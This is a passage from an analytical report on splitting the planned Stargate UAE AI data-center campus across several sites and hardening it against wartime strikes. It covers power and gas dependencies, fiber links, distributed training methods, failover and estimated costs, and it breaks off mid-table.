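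The April damage lasted longer. Habshan was soon back at 60 percent of capacity, and its operator, ADNOC Gas (2026), announced in August that it had restored supply to 85 percent.

Officials blamed debris from intercepted weapons for two fires at the Habshan gas complex on 3 April, which killed one person and injured four, according to The National's *Adnoc Gas aims to restore 80% of Habshan capacity* (2026). MEED's *Adnoc Gas expects Habshan to hit full capacity in 2027* (2026) instead describes missiles and drones striking the complex. Reuters found that Gulf governments often blame debris and seldom acknowledge major damage, so the official version deserves some doubt. If it is accurate, even successful interceptions can shut down a gas plant for months.

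At the Barakah nuclear plant, a drone hit an electrical generator outside the inner security perimeter. Unit 3 lost off-site power, the grid supply that runs a reactor's pumps and controls. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026) calls this the first known military attack to cut off-site power to an operating commercial reactor. The UAE traced the drones to Iraq, where Iran backs several militias, but nobody has independently verified who launched them.

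The strike may not have reduced the electricity supply. The UAE's nuclear regulator said every unit was operating normally, according to PBS's *Drone attack starts fire at UAE nuclear power plant* (2026). But if Unit 3 had shut down, the grid would have lost 1.4 gigawatts, more than Stargate UAE is likely to draw.

Most of the attacks on ordinary power stations have been in Kuwait. MEES reported two in one week around the start of April, and *Kuwaiti power plant and Iranian bridges bombed as conflict escalates across region* (Aldroubi, 2026) reported another in July. Later that month, the Iranian state media outlet Press TV said in *Which Persian Gulf power plants fueling US war machine* (2026) that Gulf power plants supplying US bases would be legitimate targets if anyone attacked Iran's energy infrastructure.

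Attacks on water supplies could also cut power, because many Gulf plants produce both water and electricity. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Iran attacked desalination plants in the UAE and Bahrain early in the war, which Iran denied. Such attacks then largely stopped, probably because both sides understood the consequences of losing fresh water, but both had resumed them by July. Such restraint gives power plants some fragile protection that data centers don't have.

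### Far apart on the map, together on the grid

Gas produced 71 percent of the UAE's electricity in 2024, nuclear power 23 percent and renewables 5 percent, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026). ADNOC Gas supplies 60 percent of the country's natural gas, according to *UAE President chairs ADNOC Board of Directors meeting at Habshan Complex* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025). Data centers on opposite coasts can therefore depend on the same gas complex, even if they use different power stations.

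Imports are a poor substitute in a war with Iran. The UAE has two terminals for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG), at Jebel Ali and Ruwais. Both are inside the Gulf, so cargoes from most of the world have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran has blockaded. Ships from Qatar can reach them without using the strait, but Qatar stopped making LNG on 2 March after attacks on its plants, according to MEED's *Qatar halts LNG production after attack on facilities* (2026). Qatar's announcement covered LNG and related products but did not mention the Dolphin pipeline, which also brings Qatari gas to the UAE.

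The gas system still coped better than those dependencies suggest. With Habshan at 60 percent, the UAE was missing about 2.4 billion cubic feet a day of processing capacity, more than the roughly 2.2 billion its power stations burn on an average day, assuming that half of the energy in the gas becomes electricity. Yet ADNOC Gas said it had kept disruption to customers to a minimum, and Semafor's *Domestic market lifts ADNOC Gas amid export decline* (2026) credits domestic demand with keeping the company profitable.

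Gas that the UAE couldn't export may have covered part of the loss. The export terminal on Das Island can handle about 0.75 billion cubic feet a day, so this gas would have covered less than a third of it. The rest presumably came from other plants or from cuts to industry and oil fields. Most of the evidence for a smooth response comes from the supplier, and the UAE restricts reporting on war damage, so some shortages may have gone unreported.

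The campus would use up some of that slack. Running a constant 5 gigawatts on gas alone would take about 0.7 billion cubic feet a day in efficient plants and increase the power sector's gas use by about a third. According to Debbarma (2026), in *ADNOC Gas reports Q2 2026 income*, ADNOC Gas is adding capacity, but part of it is a new processing unit at Habshan itself. That unit increases the gas supply but also the country's reliance on Habshan.

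The whole grid can also fail within seconds, because supply has to match demand at every moment. If a large plant or a major line suddenly drops out, the frequency of the current falls, and automatic switches disconnect some customers to restore the balance. If the switches act too slowly or disconnect too few customers, other power stations shut off to avoid damage, and the failure spreads. In April 2025, according to Argus, a sudden loss of power in southern Spain blacked out all of Spain and Portugal and part of France. The possible sites in the UAE are all closer to each other than Lisbon is to Barcelona, so a similar blackout could reach every one of them.

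Grid operators guard against this with fast-responding reserves. EWEC is buying batteries for this purpose, including a 400-megawatt installation at Wahat Al Zaweya. That installation would cover less than a third of one Barakah reactor's output, so the grid would still need spare capacity at other plants.

If a power shortage developed more slowly, the government would have to choose whom to cut off. It would probably protect homes, hospitals and water plants before computers that serve foreign customers, and it could order all ten sites to reduce their load at the same time.

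Dispersal would still help despite these risks. In the earlier example of 40 drones, splitting the campus into ten sites reduced the expected loss from 4.4 gigawatts to 0.9. Suppose each attack also came with a 10 percent chance of a national blackout that stopped every site. The expected loss would rise to 1.3 gigawatts for the ten sites and stay at about 4.4 for the single campus. Blackouts would account for more than a third of the ten sites' expected loss, so protecting the grid or bypassing it would help more than adding sites.

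### Generating power on site

A data center with its own power plant can disconnect from the grid and keep running through a national blackout. It also needs no long transmission line, which could make remote sites practical.

The Al Taweelah smelter, which had its own power plant, shows the main weakness of this idea. Iranian missiles and drones hit the site on 28 March. The smelter lost power and shut down so abruptly that metal solidified inside its equipment, according to SMM's *EGA Halts Al Taweelah Smelter Operations After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026). Sharjah 24's *EGA assesses impact of Iranian attacks on Al Taweelah site* (2026) lists the power plant among the damaged facilities. The owner's statement, Emirates Global Aluminium's *Update on EGA’s Al Taweelah site* (2026), is vaguer, reporting significant damage to the site and an emergency shutdown that included the plant. In Qatar,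 a drone targeted a power plant at an LNG production site, according to TRT World (2026).

A single event is therefore more likely to disable both a power plant and its customer if they are next door to each other. Losing power would do less harm to a data center than it did to the smelter, since computers can usually restart, while solidified metal can take months to clear. But the data center would be offline for as long as its power plant was, unless it also had a grid connection.

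Most on-site plants would burn gas from the same network that supplies everyone else. If Habshan failed, both the site's plant and the national grid could run short of gas. On-site gas plants protect against damaged power lines and blackouts but do little about a gas shortage.

Small plants also need proportionally more spare turbines. With 100-megawatt turbines, a 500-megawatt site needs six to keep supplying full power if one fails. Ten such sites need 60 turbines, while a single 5-gigawatt campus needs 51.

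Solar panels and batteries avoid the fuel problem. At Masdar's ratio, a 500-megawatt site would need 2.6 gigawatts of panels and 9.5 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Large desert solar farms take up very roughly 10 square kilometers per gigawatt, so the panels for that site would cover about 26 square kilometers, the announced area of the entire original campus. The UAE has enough land for this, but hardly any of it is next to a city or inside a mountain range. A smaller solar farm could still cut fuel use during the day and make stored diesel last longer.

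The most practical arrangement is probably a grid connection for normal use and on-site turbines, sized for the most urgent work, that can switch from gas to stored liquid fuel. Keeping 100 of a site's 500 megawatts running for ten days would take about 6 million liters, which fits in one storage tank about 25 meters across. Running the whole site for that long would take five such tanks. Ten days of fuel would cover only a small part of a gas shortage that lasted as long as the repairs at Habshan, which have already taken more than half a year.

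## Linking the sites, and which AI work can be divided

Even with their own electricity, the sites would need fast connections to do the work of a single campus. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* A signal and its reply would take about 2.5 milliseconds over 250 kilometers of cable, roughly the road distance from the city of Abu Dhabi to Fujairah.

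Actual delays are longer because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along them adds delay. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centers in Chicago and in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart. That is about twice the 10 milliseconds light would need in a straight fiber. Doubling the Emirati figure gives about 5 milliseconds. Whether that delay matters depends on how often the computers at one site have to wait for those at another.

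### Running models at many sites

Dividing the chips among distant sites hardly matters for inference. To answer a request, a group of chips needs a complete copy of the model in memory. A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 2 terabytes at 2 bytes each, and one 72-chip rack of Nvidia's GB300s has about ten times that much memory. The chips in a rack exchange data constantly with each other but need almost none from other racks, whether those are in the same emirate or another. A 500-megawatt site has room for about 3,500 such racks, so an operator could run thousands of copies there and send each new request to whichever site is least busy.

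A user typically waits a few hundred milliseconds for the first words of an answer, so an extra 2.5 milliseconds would lengthen the wait by about 1 percent. An AI agent that called a model 100 times in a row would take only a quarter of a second longer.

Data centers spread across the country can therefore still fulfill the project's stated purpose of serving people within 3,200 kilometers. Soliman puts the round trip between the Gulf and South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. Moving a data center across the UAE changes the Gulf figure by a few milliseconds at most, and Fujairah is slightly closer to Mumbai than Abu Dhabi is.

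### Why training is harder to divide

Training repeats the same cycle, often more than a million times. Each group of chips takes a different slice of the training data and computes how every parameter should change. The groups then exchange and average their results. They all make the same update before starting on the next slice, so one slow exchange holds up every chip.

Engineers also split the model among chips, which must exchange data many times within each cycle. They keep that traffic inside one building. The simplest way to use several sites is to give each one a full copy of the model and its own share of the data, so that the sites exchange updates only once per cycle.

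For a model with one trillion parameters, each exchange is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending that much data takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits per second and 0.16 seconds over one that carries 100. The table shows how much longer training takes if the chips stop and wait for every exchange, with the 2.5-millisecond round trip included.

| Link speed | Time per exchange | Added to a 5-second cycle | Added to a 1-second cycle |
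|---|---|---|---|
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 32 percent | 160 percent |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.16 seconds | 3 percent | 16 percent |
| 1,000 terabits per second | 0.02 seconds | 0.4 percent | 2 percent |

Epoch AI estimates that each cycle of a very large future training run would take about five seconds. A smaller model on the same chips would finish each cycle sooner, so it would need faster links.

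The table overstates the waiting time, because chips can send the updates for one part of the model while they compute the next. In the first two rows, nearly all the waiting comes from the amount of data rather than the distance. In a country as small as the UAE, the capacity of the cables matters far more than their length.

### Faster links

The direct remedy is to install more capacity between the sites. Keeping the added time to 5 percent would take 64 terabits per second for the 5-second cycle and 320 for the 1-second cycle. Epoch AI assumes that one pair of fibers can carry about 51 terabits per second in each direction, so the 5-second cycle would need two pairs and the 1-second cycle seven. A model ten times larger would need 13 and 63 pairs, respectively. Even 63 pairs is feasible, since a single land cable can hold hundreds of fibers, and the links would cost little compared with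 the data centers.

The harder part is making the links reliable. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from Meta and Harvard, reports that Meta's links between regions lose data packets more than 20 times as often as those inside a building. Under the usual protocol, the sender has to resend the lost packet and everything that followed it. A 400-gigabit connection over 250 kilometers has about 125 megabytes in transit during one round trip, so a single loss can force the sender to resend up to about that much data.

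### Exchanging updates less often

The other remedy needs much less capacity. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many cycles without exchanging data with the others. The sites then average the changes in their parameters and apply the result as one large update.

The newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), also spreads out the traffic. It divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per cycle, so each fragment is synchronized every 24 cycles. In the example above, that cuts each exchange from 16 terabits to about 0.67, which a 10-terabit-per-second link would carry in 0.07 seconds instead of 1.6. The chips keep computing during the exchange.

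The drawback is that the sites spend most of their time training slightly different models, which could make the finished model worse. So far the drop in quality seems small. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports average benchmark scores of 64.1 percent with the method and 64.4 percent with conventional training. Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than it could have with conventional methods.

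A trillion-parameter model is about 80 times larger than that. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that the method performed better relative to conventional training as the models grew. But these are Google's tests of its own method, and a company about to spend billions of dollars on one training run would probably want evidence from models much closer to a trillion parameters.

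Some training work needs neither remedy. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Any site can generate the attempts and send back the results, which are mostly text. The site needs a fresh copy of the model only every few minutes, and sending those 2 terabytes uses little of a 10-terabit link's capacity. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in large training runs to go to this kind of work and to generating training data, both of which are easier to divide among sites.

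### Evidence from training across data centers

Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn is the clearest measurement of conventional training over a long distance. Engineers trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, first with all the chips at one site and then with half at each. The split run kept over 96 percent of the single-site speed. The two data centers were about four times as far apart as Abu Dhabi and Fujairah are by road, so distance alone shouldn't prevent training across the UAE.

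The first block of Stargate UAE, though, would have about 100,000 chips, more than 30 times as many as the test. With more chips, each cycle usually takes less time while the amount of data exchanged stays the same, so the links would have to be much faster to keep the loss at 4 percent. Nvidia also sells the chips and the software, and it did not publish the speed of the link.

Meta has worked at a much larger scale but over shorter distances. Li and colleagues report that since Llama 4 it has trained models on 100,000 chips in several buildings, with high chip use and a stable network. Only 11.3 percent of the traffic traveled between buildings.

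To study longer distances, the researchers connected clusters through spools of up to 500 kilometers of fiber and reduced the capacity of the links. The best way to divide the work depended on the model. When the links had a sixteenth of full capacity, a conventional 17-billion-parameter model trained 28 percent faster if each site had a full copy. A 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, did better with its layers split between the sites, and a version with 128 experts was 49 percent faster that way.

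Distance can also matter more than the table above suggests if engineers divide the work badly. In one simulation, Li and colleagues arranged chips in groups of 1,024 that passed small pieces of data around a ring. A delay of 1 millisecond, which is what about 200 kilometers of fiber adds, slowed training sharply. Splitting the model's layers between sites reduced the slowdown. Emirati sites could therefore train a model together, but tenants would need engineers who can adapt each model to the network.

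Microsoft has gone furthest in building for training across distant sites. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that the company linked its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network and intends to train single models across both sites. Microsoft says the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread the work. It has not published measurements of how much this slows training, so its spending suggests confidence in the approach but is weaker evidence of how well it performs.

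OpenAI, the main customer of Stargate UAE, already has experience with training across several data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) lists its GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among models trained this way, although neither company has disclosed the distances between the sites.

Dedicated cables are important to these results. *GeoPipe* (2025), which describes a test with 64 Huawei processors in three data centers, identifies shared links of limited capacity as the usual bottleneck. An Emirati network using ordinary leased connections would probably have the same problem.

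### How large each site would have to be

A site technically needs only a few racks to join a training run, enough to hold one copy of the model and the extra data that training requires. In practice, sites need to be far larger, mainly because every additional site can interrupt the run.

Suppose that each site is available 99.5 percent of the time and that a conventional run needs all of them. If the 4 gigawatts of later phases were split into eight 500-megawatt sites, all eight would be available together about 96 percent of the time. With forty 100-megawatt sites, that would fall to 82 percent. More sites also mean more links to maintain and more teams to coordinate.

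Epoch AI analyzed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run split across 23 American sites of 300 to 800 megawatts, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. It concluded that the run would take at most 5 percent longer than on a single site. For 10-gigawatt clusters, Epoch AI expects companies to use sites ranging from a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

For the UAE, about 500 megawatts per site seems a sensible target, with 300 as a rough lower limit for sites meant to take part in frontier training. A 500-megawatt site would have about 250,000 chips, more than twice the number in Meta's 100,000-chip deployment. Sites of 50 or 100 megawatts would still be useful for inference and for generating training data. Soliman associates 500-megawatt campuses with regional cloud services and inference, and 5-gigawatt clusters with frontier training. That distinction is much weaker if the smaller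 sites can work together.

No single site would remain at the frontier for long. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a site that matched the record when it opened would have an eighth of the new record capacity two and a half years later. Epoch AI projects 10-gigawatt training clusters by the end of the decade, twice the size of even the undivided campus. Being able to link the sites therefore matters more than whether each has 400 or 600 megawatts.

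Ownership could be a bigger obstacle than engineering. If Microsoft rented one site and Google another, neither could train on both without the other's agreement. A tenant that wanted 2 gigawatts for one model would need contracts for four neighboring sites, and the sites would have to be linked. On one large campus, the developer could more easily give a growing tenant the building next door.

A single campus can also use more training methods. Epoch AI points out that a method that works across distant sites will also work on one campus, but the reverse is not true. If researchers invent a better method that needs much more communication, the UAE's separate sites may be unable to use it together. That risk would be smaller for Stargate UAE, because its whole gigawatt is reportedly staying in one place.

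### Moving work when a site fails

Inference is the easiest work to move. If other sites already have the model, the operator can redirect new requests within seconds. If chips fail during a conversation, the temporary data stored on them is lost, but another site can rebuild that data by processing the text again.

Customers' own data is harder to protect. Copying 100 petabytes over a 10-terabit-per-second link takes about 22 hours, and a strike may destroy the original, so the second copy has to exist beforehand. TeleGeography notes that AWS customers were responsible for their own remote backups. The operators of a new network would have to make clear who is responsible for them.

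An operator with sites 250 kilometers apart, well beyond AWS's 100-kilometer limit between availability zones, could still wait for the second site to copy the data before confirming each save. This would add 2.5 milliseconds to each save, a burden only for very busy databases. The operator could instead confirm the save first and copy the data a moment later, at the risk of losing the last few seconds of changes.

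A training run needs regular copies too. The saved state of a trillion-parameter model is typically about 14 terabytes, because it includes the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters. A 10-terabit-per-second link can send that to another site in about 11 seconds. If the operator sent a copy every ten minutes, losing a site would set the run back by about ten minutes, plus the time to restart on fewer chips.

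Decoupled DiLoCo avoids most of the restart because the other sites keep training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips in eight independent groups, training did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could also drop failed chips. The simulation covers chips that break and later return, but not the destruction of a whole site. It also assumes that the program coordinating the groups survives. In the UAE, that program would need a copy at another site, because otherwise one missile could stop the whole run.

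The surviving sites also need available chips to take over urgent work. A network that runs both training and inference can free up chips by pausing a training run.

Finally, the work needs a route to the other site. If cables connect ten sites in a ring, data can travel the other way around after one cut, although the remaining links have to carry more. A second cut can split the ring into two groups. Using one site as a hub and connecting the other nine to it takes one fewer cable, but losing the hub would isolate all the others. Like power lines, the cables need separate routes.

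### Fiber routes between the emirates

Little public information exists about the routes such a network would use. The telecom group etisalat, which traded as e& until October 2026, sells dedicated fiber between cities to companies "connecting data centers across the UAE", according to e&'s *AI Opti Connect*. The company does not publish the routes, their capacity or how much fiber is unused.

The equipment is improving quickly. The operator etisalat is installing optical systems that carry up to 1.6 terabits per second on each wavelength of light, according to tbreak's *e& UAE deploys Ciena DWDM network*. Forty such wavelengths would provide the 64 terabits per second in the earlier example. The country's second operator, du, has a national network that Nokia built with 400-gigabit technology, according to Converge Digest's *Ooredoo and du Advance 720 Tbps FIG Subsea Cable Plans*. At 400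 gigabits per second per wavelength, the same link would need 160 wavelengths.

Operators can already connect distant parts of the emirate of Abu Dhabi over land. AD Ports Group's *ADPG and e& deliver AI-ready terrestrial digital backbone across logistics infrastructure* (2026) describes a network of more than 1,000 kilometers between the company's ports and logistics sites, although it was built for sensor data and video, not for training AI models. Reaching Fujairah by several separate routes may be harder because cables have to cross or go around the mountains.

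Links to other countries matter more for inference than for training. etisalat has 20 terabits per second of international capacity and plans to exceed 500 by 2030, partly to serve the UAE's AI campuses, according to WebWire's *etisalat launches project to expand digital infrastructure*. Text needs very little capacity. If each conversation used 50 kilobits per second, a generous estimate, 20 terabits could carry 400 million conversations at once, though other internet traffic already uses much of that capacity. Four million people watching video at 5 megabits per second would use all 20 terabits.

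The international links are also vulnerable. e& promotes a cable hub in Fujairah, where Iran has repeatedly struck the port, and new routes to Europe that avoid the Red Sea. A planned cable called FIG would connect the UAE with six other countries in a loop around the Gulf. Its 24 fiber pairs are designed to carry up to 720 terabits per second, and du agreed in May to bring it ashore in the UAE, according to Fortune's *The Gulf AI boom is driving the race* (2026). If an attack cut only the international cables, the Emirati sites could still train models together and serve users at home, but customers in India or Kenya would lose access.

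## What dispersal and protection would cost

No revised budget for the campus is public, so any figure for the cost of dispersal or protection is an estimate. Any such estimate depends heavily on what the project would have cost without them.

### What a gigawatt costs

Reuters puts the cost of the 1-gigawatt first phase at $30 billion, the bottom of Soliman's range of $30–50 billion for building a gigawatt of AI computing. At those rates, the 4 gigawatts of later phases would cost $120–200 billion on the original site.

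The range is wide partly because a "gigawatt" can mean the power for the computers alone or for the whole facility. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of computer power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Stargate UAE's gigawatt seems to cover only the computers, so $30 billion looks low for it.

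Newer chips also raise the cost per gigawatt. The broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion with Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia's figure was $50–60 billion, which Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon attributed to more expensive chips still to come. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, has since put the next generation, Vera Rubin, at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Nobody has started building the later phases, so $47 billion is probably a better guide to their cost than $30 billion.

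The table splits four of these estimates into computing equipment and everything else on the site. The fourth comes from *Everything that is built around the chips*, a newsletter from the Indian broker Groww.

| Estimate, per gigawatt | Computing equipment | Buildings, power and cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |
| Bernstein | about $20 billion | about $15 billion | $35 billion |
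| Foxconn (Vera Rubin) | about $32 billion | about $15 billion | $47 billion |
| Groww | about $17 billion | $11.3 billion | about $28 billion |

Only Epoch AI gives both parts of the split directly. The Bernstein split uses Bernstein's figures for one rack, $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. The Foxconn split is based on 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, and the Groww split is based on Groww's estimate that buildings and their systems make up 40 percent of the total.

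The estimates differ by $15 billion for computing equipment but by less than $4 billion for the buildings. Dispersal and protection would mainly affect building costs, because chips cost the same in Fujairah as in Abu Dhabi.

Power stations are a further expense. Abu Dhabi's program to supply its AI data centers costs AED 36 billion ($9.8 billion), a quarter of it for the grid (Aguinaldo, 2025, *Abu Dhabi balances AI and net zero with $9.8bn infra spend*). The solar farm and batteries account for an estimated $6 billion. Aguinaldo inferred that the gas plant would cost about $1.35 billion, but TAQA later put the cost at AED 3.6 billion, or just under $1 billion.

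If that program provides 1 gigawatt of dependable power, supplying 4 more gigawatts the same way would cost about $39 billion. The country would need those power stations with or without dispersal. Their owners normally recover the cost through electricity prices, so adding it to a data center's running costs, which already include electricity, would count it twice.

### Why some reports give $10 billion

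In November, IT Business Net reported that the partners put the investment in a 1-gigawatt cluster at up to $10 billion. The article doesn't explain what the figure includes or cite a source for it.

The $10 billion most likely pays for the buildings, power and cooling but not the chips. *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an anonymous compilation of industry figures, gives $10–12 million per megawatt for a standard US data center without servers, or $10–12 billion per gigawatt. Electrical systems account for 40 to 45 percent of that cost and cooling for about 20 percent. Liquid cooling and denser power equipment for AI add $2.5–5 million per megawatt, which would explain why Epoch AI's figure for buildings is $14 billion.

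$10 billion and $30 billion can both be reasonable prices for the same gigawatt, so the difference between them does not mean the project has tripled in cost. The power program's $9.8 billion is a separate expense, although it is close to the $10 billion figure.

### What dispersal adds

If the later phases become eight 500-megawatt sites, each site will need its own spare power line. The total number of lines would then rise from 9 to 16 if each line carries 500 megawatts, or from 17 to 24 if each carries 250, an increase of roughly 40 to 80 percent.

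The cost of those connections is much less certain. Abu Dhabi's program allots about $2.45 billion to the grid for its first gigawatt or so. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, is borrowing up to $373 million for substations, lines and connections for up to 1 gigawatt. The Saudi loan may not cover the whole cost, and the Abu Dhabi figure probably includes long lines from new power stations. If costs rose in proportion to the number of lines, dispersal would add $0.6 billion at the Saudi rate and $7.8 billion at the Abu Dhabi rate.

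Recent contracts suggest that substations alone would not add much to the cost. MEED reports a $32.5 million contract for one in Riyadh and an estimated $100 million for two others in the same province. Adding seven substations at $50 million each would cost $350 million. Remote sites would be expensive mainly because of the power lines.

Staff and guards would add even less to the cost. If each site needed 200 extra people at $50,000 a year, all eight would cost $80 million a year, less than a tenth of a percent of the price of building them. Fiber would also be a small part of the total. A 1,000-kilometer ring would cost $100 million at an assumed $100,000 per kilometer. A ring twice as long, at $250,000 per kilometer including optical equipment, would cost $500 million.

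Smaller sites could also lose some savings from buying and building in bulk. Epoch AI models the yearly cost of a 1-gigawatt US data center at $8.5 million per megawatt, compared with $10.8 million in an earlier model of a 100-megawatt one. This 21 percent difference overstates the benefit of size, because the newer model also uses different servers and updated prices. Going from one large campus to 500-megawatt sites should matter much less, because tenants or G42 can still order chips for all the sites together and a builder can repeat one design eight times. An increase of 1 to 5 percent in the building cost seems reasonable, though it is a guess.

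Spare computing capacity would cost far more than any of these. Keeping 500 megawatts free to take over from a failed site would require about $15 billion to $23.5 billion of equipment and buildings, at $30 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Owners would probably avoid that cost by interrupting less urgent work when a site failed.

### What protection adds

Integrated Security Systems, which sells ballistic and blast-proof panels, estimates that security features such as perimeter walls and protection for servers add about 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center, according to Fattah and colleagues, who do not specify whether the data center's cost includes the chips.

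| Cost to which the percentage applies | 5 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion (a gigawatt with its chips) | $1.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $10 billion (the building, power and cooling) | $0.5 billion | $0.7 billion |

The smaller base is more plausible because a wall costs the same whether the racks behind it hold new chips or old ones, and a security contractor usually bases its price on the building. ISS also has an interest in making protection look affordable. Its estimate covers the kind of work it sells, so it probably leaves out excavation, air defense, and the spare power and cooling that Reuters's sources described.

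Generators and turbines account for about 6 percent of Bernstein's $35 billion per gigawatt, and cooling for about 4 percent. A complete spare set of both would therefore cost about $3.5 billion, several times as much as the walls. Extra pumps and coolers for only the most urgent tenth of the work would cost about $350 million.

Burying a data center in flat desert could cost far less than the computing equipment inside it is worth. Suppose a 500-megawatt hall has 150,000 square meters of floor. Digging a pit 15 meters deep would cost $45 million at $20 per cubic meter, and a reinforced concrete roof 3 meters thick would cost $225 million at $500 per cubic meter. Doubling the total to allow for walls, columns and ventilation brings it to about $0.5 billion. These quantities and prices are assumptions, and the real cost could easily be three times as high. But the equipment would be worth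 $9–16 billion, so even $1.5 billion might be worth paying to save it.

Mountain halls cost more to dig, but the military would need far less space. If a 50-megawatt facility and its tunnels required excavating 300,000 cubic meters at $300 per cubic meter, the digging would cost $90 million. The building systems for that capacity would cost $500–700 million at any site, so excavation is unlikely to make the project unaffordable.

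Air defense is harder to price because much of the cost comes from using it. A Patriot interceptor costs very roughly $4 million. If the UAE had fired two at each of the 563 missiles that Long War Journal counted, it would have spent about $4.5 billion. A Patriot battery with its first load of missiles costs $1 billion or more. Short-range defenses such as guns, jammers and small interceptor drones are much cheaper, and $50–200 million per site is a reasonable assumption.

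### Who would pay

G42 would probably pay first, since it is paying for the buildings and likely owns the chips that OpenAI will use. Soliman reports that under many Gulf agreements the states provide the capital, which greatly reduces the American companies' risk. Much of the extra cost would therefore be paid with money that the Emirati state controls or guarantees.

In July, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, raised $49 billion for AI deals, according to Fattah and colleagues. Even if all of it went to the later phases, it would cover less than half of their original cost. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* confirms that some of the money is also promised to American data centers, including OpenAI's own. Spending more on concrete in the UAE would not increase that obligation, but adding 500 megawatts of spare capacity might.

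G42 could pass some of the cost on to its tenants through rent. In Epoch AI's model, each dollar of building cost adds about 13 cents a year over the building's life, including a return for investors. At that rate, $0.7 billion of hardening would add about $90 million a year, or about 1 percent, to the $8.5 billion yearly cost of owning and running a gigawatt. American tenants could easily afford that. The chips' lifespan affects the yearly cost far more in the same model, which puts it at $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

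Long-range air defense belongs in the defense budget, because the same battery would also protect homes and airports. Short-range weapons for one data center are more like a business expense. Soliman wants developers to include security in their costs from the start instead of expecting someone else to pay for it, and warns that infrastructure that makes no financial sense will not get built. The distinction may matter less in the UAE, since the state backs both G42 and the armed forces. It would matter more if G42 wanted foreign investors, who would need to know which costs they were sharing.

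### War insurance and lenders

Ordinary commercial policies exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover. Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said $100 million of it cost $5 million a year in April, up from $250,000 before the war (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). He also said the most a developer could buy for one data center had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million. S&P Global Ratings gave a higher price for Gulf real estate, 6 to 8 percent of the property's value (Business Insurance, 2026, *Middle East firms rush for war cover*). Prices may have changed since then.

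The limit on cover matters more than the price. If it applied separately to each property, eight sites could get $800 million of cover, compared with $100 million for one campus. But that is less than 1 percent of the $120 billion the eight sites would cost at the lower rate, so G42 or the state would have to bear almost all of the risk. MEED's *Insurers will only cover a fraction of war damage* similarly concludes that the owners of oil and gas facilities and their governments will have to pay for most of the rebuilding.

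The April insurance price is still useful for judging whether protection is worth the money. At 5 percent, insuring $9 billion of chips would cost $450 million a year, if insurers offered that much cover. Burying the chips might have a one-time cost of about the same amount.

MEED also expects lenders to pay more attention to war damage. The UAE's power projects can depend heavily on loans. TAQA borrowed about 85 percent of the gas plant's cost from banks that included HSBC, Germany's KfW and two Chinese banks. That plant has a 24-year contract with a state buyer, which most of the later phases don't have. Khazna raised $2.62 billion from Emirati banks before the war, according to Zawya. At $12 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips, that would cover the buildings and equipment for only about 220 megawatts. The insurance broker Marsh, which earns money by arranging political-risk cover, argues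 that such cover can help developers borrow on better terms.

Investors disagree about the risk. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data center operators in the region, told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred, some international investors were going ahead almost as before, and others preferred to wait. One large private equity group was looking for Gulf data centers to buy. In March, investors and analysts already expected the UAE to remain active, though perhaps with some of its data centers abroad, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026).

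Finding long-term tenants is probably a bigger problem for the UAE than paying for construction. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers the Gulf's projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Smaller sites limit that risk a little, because G42 could wait for a tenant before starting each one. It could also build a single campus in stages, but it would have to pay for more of the shared power equipment up front.

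### A low and a high estimate for the later phases

Both estimates assume 4 gigawatts spread across eight 500-megawatt sites. The buildings, power and cooling cost $12 billion per gigawatt in the low case and $14.6 billion in the high case, or $48 billion and $58 billion in total.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
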